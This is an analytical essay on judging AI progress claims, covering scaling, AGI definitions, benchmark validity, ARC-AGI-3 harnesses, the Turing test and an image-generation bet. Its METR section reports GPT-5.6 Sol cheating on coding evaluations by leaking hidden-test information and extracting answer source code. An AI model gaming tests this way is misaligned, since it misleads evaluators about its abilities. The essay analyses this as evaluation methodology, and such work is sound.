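
### What Marcus claimed about scaling

Marcus has since described his 2022 essay about the wall as an argument about scaling alone. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he writes that scaling "as it was then defined" couldn't by itself solve problems with reasoning and hallucination (a model making things up). By scaling, he means adding data and computing power to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In an undated post on X, he complains that many people misremember the essay, which he says wasn't about AI's upper limits. He told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI.

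*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) largely supports Marcus. It says there are "serious holes in the scaling argument", argues that predicting words isn't the same as comprehension, and warns that Kaplan's scaling laws might not hold forever. It also recommends combining deep learning with other methods. Marcus held this view before language models improved. His slides for a 2023 talk, *A very very brief history of AI so far*, quote what he wrote in the New Yorker in 2012, that deep learning was a better ladder but that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon.

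But Marcus's later summary leaves out the essay's suggestion that deep learning might already be reaching its limits. In *Deep Learning*, a critical review from 2018, he had written that deep learning might well be approaching a wall. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) dates the first signs that pure scaling might be hitting a wall to November 2024. By his own account, then, those signs appeared more than two and a half years after the essay. Because he hedged, this isn't a clear miss, but the essay gets no credit for the timing.

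His summary is also narrower than what he claimed in 2020. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus considered improving GPT-2 with larger data sets, additions to those data sets and a better architecture, and said that a more fundamental rethink was necessary. His "strongest, most central claim" was that AI systems need detailed internal models of the world, and that without them they will "forever resemble GPT-2". This claim covers a whole family of methods, so a new training method is exempt only if it produces such models.

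He could defend the 2020 claim by replying that newer models still get some things right without being dependable, which is the resemblance he had in mind. Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had 15 times the computing power of its predecessor, yet its output to him described a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Montana that never happened. But GPT-4 answered many of his old questions correctly, so he needs to say how rare errors would have to be for the resemblance to end. It's also possible that large models have learned internal models of the world from text, in which case his claim could be true and his pessimism about deep learning wrong. The 2020 paper doesn't settle this, because it describes what internal models should do but gives no test for whether a neural network has learned one.

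Marcus does concede a small miss in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. He admits that the 2022 essay didn't anticipate how well something like Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports, might work. He calls the essay "bang on" in most other respects and doesn't say which sentence in it Deep Research contradicts.

The claim that pure scaling won't produce AGI was risky in 2022, when several labs were planning much larger models. It is much less risky now, because the leading labs combine pretraining with other methods, so there may never be a purely scaled model to refute it. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Belle and Marcus were still arguing against the idea that scaling is all you need.

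Marcus's evidence for the narrow claim is also weaker than it looks. *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* quotes a remark that Meta's huge Llama 4 did no better than smaller models trained to reason. That shows that reasoning training helps, but testing whether size had stopped helping would require comparing Llama 4 with a smaller model trained in the same way.

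### Whether tool use proves him right

*How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* also argues that recent models support the case for neurosymbolic AI. This approach combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with programs that follow explicit rules. OpenAI's o3 can write and run Python programs to work out an answer. Because these programs follow explicit rules, Marcus counts o3 as neurosymbolic, and he quotes Chollet, who agrees. Marcus's favourite evidence is a graph that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, adding computing power raised scores by less and less, while adding tools raised them a lot. But the tools included web search as well as Python, so the graph doesn't show how much of the gain came from running programs.

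In an online discussion of the essay *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one reader found the argument funny. The reader wrote that if giving a model Python is a win for Marcus's approach, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022.

Marcus's earlier texts show that he didn't stretch his definition of a hybrid after o3 succeeded. In 2020 he already counted Google Search as a hybrid, along with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and a robot hand from OpenAI that turned a Rubik's cube while an ordinary algorithm worked out the moves. He named AlphaGo again in 2022. *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) states the forecast in its title and appeared several months before OpenAI announced o3. Marcus has also consistently welcomed the trend, and in another undated post he denies that he sees the labs' use of such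 tools as a failure.

However, his 2020 paper made two claims of different strength. The weaker is that AI needs some rule-following machinery in its toolkit, and the stronger is that it needs detailed internal models of the world. A language model that runs Python supports only the weaker claim, so "vindicated" is fair only for that one. He had called the claim about internal models the central one, and he acknowledges in the 2025 essay that systems still can't build such models properly. He also writes that neurosymbolic AI is probably necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

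The weaker claim is also becoming hard to disprove. The 2025 essay credits the symbolic tradition with Python, with the way reasoning models try several solutions and combine them, and with training data that developers generate by rules. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which Marcus counts as neurosymbolic, together reached the silver-medal standard for the Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025, OpenAI and DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI said that its model had used no tools. If "neurosymbolic" requires a separate rule-following program, then a purely neural system did better than the 2024 hybrids, but if trying several solutions is enough, the gold medals count as further support for Marcus.

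Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), would count the same success as evidence for the other side. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power. Scientific American reports that he still holds this view and thinks adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". When a model finds a solution by searching, Marcus can therefore credit symbols and Sutton can credit computation.

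According to Marcus's essay, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2018 that recent progress had come from taking in data, "not from people putting programs inside", and compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. The remarks Marcus quotes can be read in two ways. If Hinton meant that neural networks would do best without any help from ordinary programs, o3's use of Python counts against him. A defender could say that he meant programs that people build into the network's reasoning, and that a model using Python is like a person using a calculator.

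Marcus could make his claim falsifiable again by predicting what models will fail to do without tools. He cites a study in which Apple researchers asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, without writing code. The models failed at eight rings. He could predict that models without code will still fail at eight rings in 2028, or predict how many points Python will add to a model's maths score.

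### What counts as scaling

Marcus says that "scaling" still means what it meant in 2022, while many proponents say that it now means more. In 2019 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the New Yorker (reprinted in The Gradient) that GPT-2 would do amazing things given the compute and data. Kaplan's scaling laws covered only training. In *Scaling hypothesis*, Gwern expected increasingly sophisticated behaviour to emerge as researchers trained larger networks.

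By late 2024 several insiders thought that this was slowing down. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall* reports that Sutskever himself acknowledged in a Reuters interview that scaling had plateaued. He was talking about pretraining. That same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall". Two months earlier OpenAI had released o1, which improved with more reinforcement learning and with more computation while answering. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed to computation at answer time as the next thing to scale, and in January 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia described three scaling laws, for pretraining, later training and answering.

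If a proponent said in 2022 that bigger pretraining runs would be enough, o1 doesn't make that claim true. The proponent found another way to improve the models and called that scaling too. Sutskever acknowledged that the original prediction had failed when he told Reuters about the plateau in pretraining. Altman didn't acknowledge this in his post, because he didn't specify which kind of scaling had no wall.

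Some proponents can reply that they never meant only pretraining. Sutton had included search in 2019. The slogan Marcus quotes most often comes from Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who wrote in May 2022 that it was "all about scale now" and that the game was over. Marcus's 2025 article cuts the quotation off after "bigger, safer, compute efficient", but the original post went on to list faster sampling, smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". De Freitas therefore didn't broaden his definition of scale afterwards. But if scale includes smarter memory and innovative data, the claim that scale is everything means little more than that engineers will keep improving the models, and it's hard to imagine what would refute it.

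The narrower claims about o1 could be proved wrong. OpenAI published curves showing that its accuracy on a maths competition rose with more reinforcement learning and more time spent on answers. If the curves had flattened with later models, anyone could have seen it. In Lakatos's terms, these claims are progressive because they predict something new about a measurable quantity. "Scaling still works" resembles an epicycle when proponents don't specify what is being scaled and what should improve, because they can name another input whenever one stops helping.

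A scorer can use the definition each speaker gave or cited at the time. Marcus's 2022 essay cites Kaplan, so it is fair to grade it on parameters, data and training compute. By that definition, o1's reasoning isn't a success for scaling alone. It also isn't evidence that pretraining had stopped mattering, because o1's reinforcement learning began from a large pretrained model, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much each contributed. Finding out would require applying the same reinforcement learning to pretrained models of several sizes. If the larger ones gained much more, pretraining would deserve a good part of the credit.

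### What counts as AGI

Either side can benefit from changing the definition of AGI. A skeptic can raise the standard whenever a system gets near it, and a proponent can lower it until a system meets it.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In February 2025, Altman called AGI a weakly defined term and said that it generally meant a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Matching people is easier than outperforming them, "many fields" may cover far less than most economically valuable work, and his wording omits "autonomous". Altman added a footnote saying that he didn't intend to change the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which a declaration of AGI would have affected Microsoft's rights. He can therefore reply that he was explaining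 the idea to general readers, not replacing the charter's definition. He also wrote this before OpenAI had declared that it had reached AGI. Still, a prediction of AGI in his sense could hardly fail, because he didn't say how many fields it had to cover or how complex the problems had to be.

In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. That settles who decides, but the companies didn't publish the criteria the panel would use.

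The policy researcher Helen Toner thinks the term "AGI" is no longer useful. *Summits and Goalposts* quotes her as saying that around 2006 it helped people distinguish a general system from one that could only filter spam or detect credit card fraud. A vague term was good enough for that. Current systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

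The dispute in 2026 over whether AGI had already arrived was largely of this kind. In February, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argued in Nature that it had. They said that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike mind, since no person is perfect or masters everything either. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), published a few months earlier by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, requires a system to match a well-educated adult across ten broad abilities. They gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Chen and colleagues can reply that a person who can't form new memories is still intelligent, and Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that such a person couldn't hold down most jobs. These replies are about what should count as AGI rather than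 what the models can do, so better test results wouldn't settle the dispute.

Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with researchers who expect AGI much sooner than he does. The definition gives each model a percentage score, and they published it before any model reached 100%. If a model reaches 100% and Marcus says it still isn't AGI, he will have to say that the definition was wrong, and so will a proponent who co-wrote it and announces AGI at 80%.

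## Whether passing a test settles the claim

When a model passes a test that skeptics expected it to fail, the skeptics often reply that the test doesn't measure the ability they meant. Proponents often say the same when a model fails. Either reply can be right, but a scorer shouldn't accept it without evidence.

Both replies concern construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability people use it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits like personality, which, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two ways to check it. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, so a model that does well on one set of maths problems should do well on others. Those scores should also be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities.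 If models' maths scores followed their reading scores just as closely, the maths problems might mostly be testing reading.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was claimed to measure, 32% compared the models' results with people's, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

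### Reasons for discounting a result

People tend to discount a result for the same few reasons, each of which is a factual claim that someone can check. One involves the harness, the software around a model during a test, such as tools, memory and retries.

| Objection | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **To a pass:** the model had seen the questions | Its score drops on new questions of equal difficulty | Its score holds up on questions written after its training |
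| It used a shortcut | It fails when the shortcut would give a wrong answer | It still succeeds on those questions |
| It used brute-force search | Its score collapses under a limit on attempts | It needs about as many attempts as a person |
| The harness did the work | The gain disappears on tasks the harness's designers hadn't seen | The same harness helps with many unfamiliar tasks |
| **To a failure:** the prompt was poor | A better prompt, chosen on other questions, fixes the failure | Several reasonable prompts give the same result |
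| The model lacked a tool | The tool fixes the failure, and people had something equivalent | The model fails with the tool too |
| People would fail as well | People do badly under the same conditions | People do well under those conditions |

Test questions can contaminate a model's training data without anyone intending to cheat, because many tests are online. Bean and colleagues also describe a less direct form of contamination, in which researchers keep improving their methods on one popular benchmark until the methods suit that benchmark specifically. They report that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and that contamination was the likely cause.

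An objection to a test result can be correct and still explain only part of the score. Suppose a model gets 90% on published questions and 80% on new ones that are equally hard. Contamination may explain the ten-point difference, but a skeptic can't use it to dismiss the 80%.

Whether an objection matters also depends on the claim. Deep Blue's reliance on search is a good reason to doubt that it was thinking, but it has no bearing on the prediction that no computer would beat the world champion.

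Proponents can misuse their objections too. Someone who tries 50 prompts and reports the best score is reporting a score that is partly luck. To show that the original prompt was at fault, they should choose a better one using practice questions and then test it on new ones.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a better test of understanding than the Turing test. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." A system has to identify whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

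Levesque designed his rules to block shortcuts. They excluded a pair of sentences in which a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast (or so slow), since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The test would use one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so that a trick like always picking the nearer noun would work only half the time. The remaining sentences seemed to require knowledge of the world. To solve the trophy sentence, people use the fact that something won't fit in a container if it is too big or the container is too small.

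*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues (2022), describes how models came to pass the test. Davis and another co-author, Leora Morgenstern, helped create the challenge, and Gary Marcus is also a co-author. Six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best answered 58% of 60 related pronoun questions correctly. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original sentences, 57.1%, to 2018. In May 2019 Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5%, and by November another team had reached 90.1%, close to the roughly 95% that people get. Both teams gave a pretrained language model extra training on pronoun questions.

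Word associations explain only a little of this success. Researchers found that they could solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more than repairing trees, so word association favors the right answer. A system that solved those 37 and guessed the rest would score about 57%. To reach 90.1%, it would have to get about 89% of the other 236 right.

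Better evidence for discounting the pass comes from Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who argued that it was partly due to lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked in from the training data. When they corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly. But they concentrated on models with extra training on the task, as Kocijan and colleagues point out, so their result doesn't explain why later models succeeded without that training.

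Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to grade, but wasn't an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to use it too. They now call this a mistake and say that machine learning did well "in contrast to our expectations and predictions". They doubt that any set of many small, similar questions can test common sense. They suggest, as one alternative, having systems read a long document and answer open questions about it in their own words, though this would be harder to grade.

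Kocijan and colleagues revised their view fairly, because they record that their prediction failed. Douglas Hofstadter deserves more credit as a forecaster. In February 2011, eight years before a machine passed the test, he wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow problem without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues also claim that machines still lack reliable common sense, which needs separate evidence. Part of what they cite is Marcus and Davis's 2020 work on GPT-3's mistakes, which used questions that Marcus and Davis had selected for being hard.

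### The Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to decide which is the person. Turing also made a forecast that is unusually easy to grade. He thought that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the person correctly after five minutes of questioning.

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 students in San Diego and 158 online workers. In each game, a judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games.

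Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with two prompts each. In the basic prompt, they told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it background such as the rules and recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to act like an introverted 19-year-old who writes very short messages, uses slang and doesn't know much about the world. As controls, they used ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o with the basic prompt.

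| System | Students took it for the human | Online workers took it for the human | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The ELIZA control matters because inattentive judges would pick the machine as the human about half the time. The judges in the study picked ELIZA much less often, so they could tell at least some machines from people. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 clearly beat the human players in both groups. Llama's result with the students is weaker evidence, because 49 wins in 108 games is compatible with no difference from the human players but also with judges being right more than 60% of the time.

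Turing's forecast came true, though well after 2000. Judges were right 27% of the time when GPT-4.5 had the persona prompt and 64% of the time when it had the basic prompt, both below the 70% limit in Turing's forecast.

It is much less clear what the pass shows about intelligence. Turing argued that if we can't tell a machine from a person, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. A common objection is that people are poor judges because they readily see humanlike qualities in simple programs. The experiment partly supports this objection, since judges took ELIZA for the human in nearly a quarter of games. Some chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

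The judges also rarely tested reasoning. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited writing style to explain their verdicts. The most accurate judges said something strange to see how the other party would react, or tried to override a model's instructions.

A skeptic might credit the result to whoever wrote the persona prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that ELIZA's performance also came from its programmers, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. They had chosen the prompt in an earlier exploratory study, so its success probably wasn't luck. They also argue that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in every game it won. This argument is less convincing, because a judge may find a short, slangy message more human than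 a real person's careful answer. Jones and Bergen accept that the test directly measures how humanlike a system seems, and is at best indirect evidence of intelligence.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar test in Finnish, which the researchers expected to be harder for a model. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. This result met the criterion the researchers had registered in advance, but with so few games, the judges could still have had a modest advantage.

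These results refute the claim that machines couldn't fool ordinary people in a five-minute chat, but not the same claim about expert judges or hour-long conversations.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet introduced the ARC puzzles in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or by building in the solution. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. Every ARC puzzle has its own rule for turning one coloured grid into another, so memorised answers shouldn't help.

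The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two more versions.

| Version | What the solver does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from a few pairs of grids | About 20% in 2020; 55.5% in the 2024 competition; up to 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Does the same with more complex rules | Under 5% at release; 24% in the 2025 competition |
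| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Works out how to win unfamiliar games by playing them | 0.5% at release; 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol; 30.2% for Claude Opus 5; 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |

The competition scores come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), which notes that entrants worked under tight limits on computing power. Such limits still make scores hard to compare. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of system for ARC-AGI-3. Competition systems have one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet access. Other systems run leading models without those limits, and their developers report their own scores on the public games.

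Skeptics had some good reasons to discount success on the first two versions of ARC-AGI. The winner in 2020 used brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports a sign of contamination in Google's Gemini 3. The prompt presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or which colour each number stands for, yet Gemini correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This strongly suggests that Gemini was trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score. The foundation suspects that models had also been trained, deliberately or not, on many similar puzzles, so it made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 quite different from the public ones.

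An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the model needs to complete a level, compared with people who completed the same level. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets (10/20)² = 25% for the level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so a model that plays the first level of every five-level game as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck would score 1/15, or about 7%. A model can therefore make some progress and still score near zero.

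The human baseline is also easy to misread. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also objected to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once it got too long. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. If we also use OpenAI's estimate of the human score, the model scores 38% against 48% for people, instead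 of 13% against 100%.

OpenAI had an interest in this result, and the public games are easier than the private ones. But ARC Prize later ran its own test of GPT-6 Astra on games it doesn't publish, and the harness again made a large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations.

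The gap comes mainly from what the model can retain. ARC Prize's figures don't separate the two memory features, so it's unclear which matters more. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", which suggests preserving long stretches of reasoning may not be the main cause.

The adapter did not solve the games for Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example of a harness that did solve a game for a model. Researchers built harnesses around three public games, and one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's adapter contains no strategies for particular games, and it helped on nearly all the unpublished ones. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call.

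The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows what Astra can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Both scores are legitimate, but comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, exaggerates the improvement. TNW admits that it made this comparison. Under equal conditions, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

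OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize also admits that, before the launch, it wrongly predicted that AI would still need more actions than people even when it solved a game.

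### New versions and old claims

ARC Prize can reasonably say that it announced its policy of issuing new versions. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described the coming third version and the abilities it would test, two months before its release. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the remaining gap between AI and people is a moving target that requires new versions as AI improves. In December 2024, when o3 did well on the first version, Chollet said that passing it didn't amount to AGI. He added that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

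However, this policy doesn't cancel claims about the earlier versions. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a system with human-level performance on ARC could learn, from a few demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require humanlike intelligence. A scorer should still grade that claim now that models do well on the first version. Commentators who cited low ARC scores as evidence that AGI was far off should also have become less confident of that as the scores rose, whatever ARC Prize does next.

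The next version may be a bigger change. *ARC Prize 2025* says that every version should be "easy for humans, hard for AI". After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Most people can't do either easily. If ARC Prize drops the requirement that tasks be easy for people because it can no longer find such tasks that AI fails, then AGI will have arrived by Chollet's 2024 rule. ARC Prize hasn't settled on a design, so it can still keep the requirement or explain why it is dropping it.

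### METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. It calls this length the 50% time horizon. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June on over 100 coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, these tasks take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

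GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its early submissions that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
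|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This reasonably measures how often the model completes a task as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids that problem but removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes treats stealing an answer as equivalent to working it out, and produces a figure far beyond the length of any task in the set.

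METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models. Testers could learn more by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again. They could also vary the instructions, since METR thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats.

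Suppose someone had predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would be above 16 hours. A proponent could cite 270 hours and call the prediction correct, while a skeptic could cite 11.3 hours and call it wrong. If the prediction referred to METR's standard method, 11.3 hours is the right figure, because METR had adopted that rule before it saw the result. But the confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so a careful scorer would leave the prediction unresolved unless the person who made it had agreed to use the point estimate.

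### When a result should be binding

If a skeptic predicted that no system would pass a test, a pass should count against that prediction even if the test measures very little. If the claim was about an ability such as common sense, a pass should refute it only if the skeptic agreed beforehand that passing requires that ability. In both cases, the questions have to be new to the model, the system has to follow the agreed rules on tools, memory and attempts, and someone other than the developer should run the test. A skeptic who then wants to discount the pass needs evidence, such as a drop in the score on rewritten questions, and can discount it only by the size of the drop.

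A failure should count against a proponent who predicted a pass by a certain date, if the system had a fair chance. The proponent or the developer could use practice questions to choose the prompt and harness, but would then have to accept the result on the real ones. If the prediction was that AI would match people, ordinary people should take the same test under comparable conditions, with both having access to their recent reasoning. A failure under these conditions refutes the prediction for that date, though a later model may still pass.

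For ARC-AGI-3, the two sides would need to name a harness in advance. Suppose they had agreed only that a model would "solve" the benchmark if it scored above a certain threshold on the unpublished games by the end of September 2026. With a threshold of 50%, the proponent would have won on either harness. With a threshold of 80%, the winner would depend on which harness was used, and they had not specified one.

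## The image-composition bet of 2022–2025

In June 2022, Scott Alexander and one of his readers agreed on what an image generator would have to draw to settle a disagreement about AI. They wrote down the prompts, the passing mark, the date and the name of a judge. People still argued for three years about whether a model had passed, and once one had, they argued about what that meant.

The disagreement began with Alexander's *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows*, which described his attempts to get window designs from OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The model easily drew Charles Darwin studying finches. But when he asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, one result showed a figure that was half human and half raven. DALL-E 2 was bad at compositionality, which means combining the parts of a description as specified.

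Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these mistakes, and expected them to go away "with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. He believed DALL-E 2 made the mistakes because it had no internal model of the world, and wrote, "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me." A problem is AI-complete if solving it would take an AI with roughly a person's general abilities. Vitor offered to bet and asked for ideas on how to make the claim testable.

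Alexander proposed that on 1 June 2025 they would give the best image generator of the time, which he would choose, five prompts:

- a stained glass picture of a woman in a library, with the raven and the key
- a factory scene, painted in oils, in which a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- a desert scene in the style of digital art, with a child on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- an astronaut in space, rendered in 3D, who is holding a fox that wears lipstick
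- a farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball in hand, drawn as pixel art

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, on at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". Otherwise Vitor would win. If they disagreed about the result, Gwern would decide.

Allowing ten attempts per prompt made the test much easier than "every particular" suggests. Suppose a model draws any of these scenes correctly one time in ten. Its chance of producing at least one correct image in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and its chance of doing so for at least three of the five prompts is about 77%. So Alexander would probably have won the bet with a model that got nine images out of ten wrong. Vitor later said he realised soon after agreeing that the best-of-ten rule was too generous, but he didn't try to withdraw.

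### Three prompts or one

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Google hadn't released Imagen, and an employee who read his blog had run the prompts for him. Another Google model, Parti, got two of the five prompts right, and a third on the eleventh image.

Imagen wasn't allowed to draw people, so Alexander replaced the people in the prompts with robots. The terms included nothing about robots. Alexander later wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to the change, but Vitor denied it. The change mattered most for the farmer prompt. Alexander accepted a robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer" because he thought asking for a robot had made the prompt harder. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, failing it on the same prompt because its farmer stood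 in front of the cathedral instead of inside it.

Many readers thought he had graded Imagen too generously. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs people to rate the output of AI models, then had ten of his raters judge whether each image matched its prompt. They clearly accepted only the cat, with nine out of ten approving the best picture. They split five to five on the llama, because some thought the object on its rear was a globe, or that the robot might be holding it. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer or stood in a cathedral, and most of the balls looked more orange than red.

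| Date | Model | Grader | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 (cat, llama, farmer) |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 (cat) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 (cat, farmer) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander, looking back in 2025 | 3 of 5 (cat, llama, farmer) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5 of 5 |

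Alexander needed both the llama and farmer pictures to count, so he would still have been one short even if a single rater had changed their mind about the bell. The color of the ball didn't decide the result either, because the farmer picture also lacked a farmer and a cathedral.

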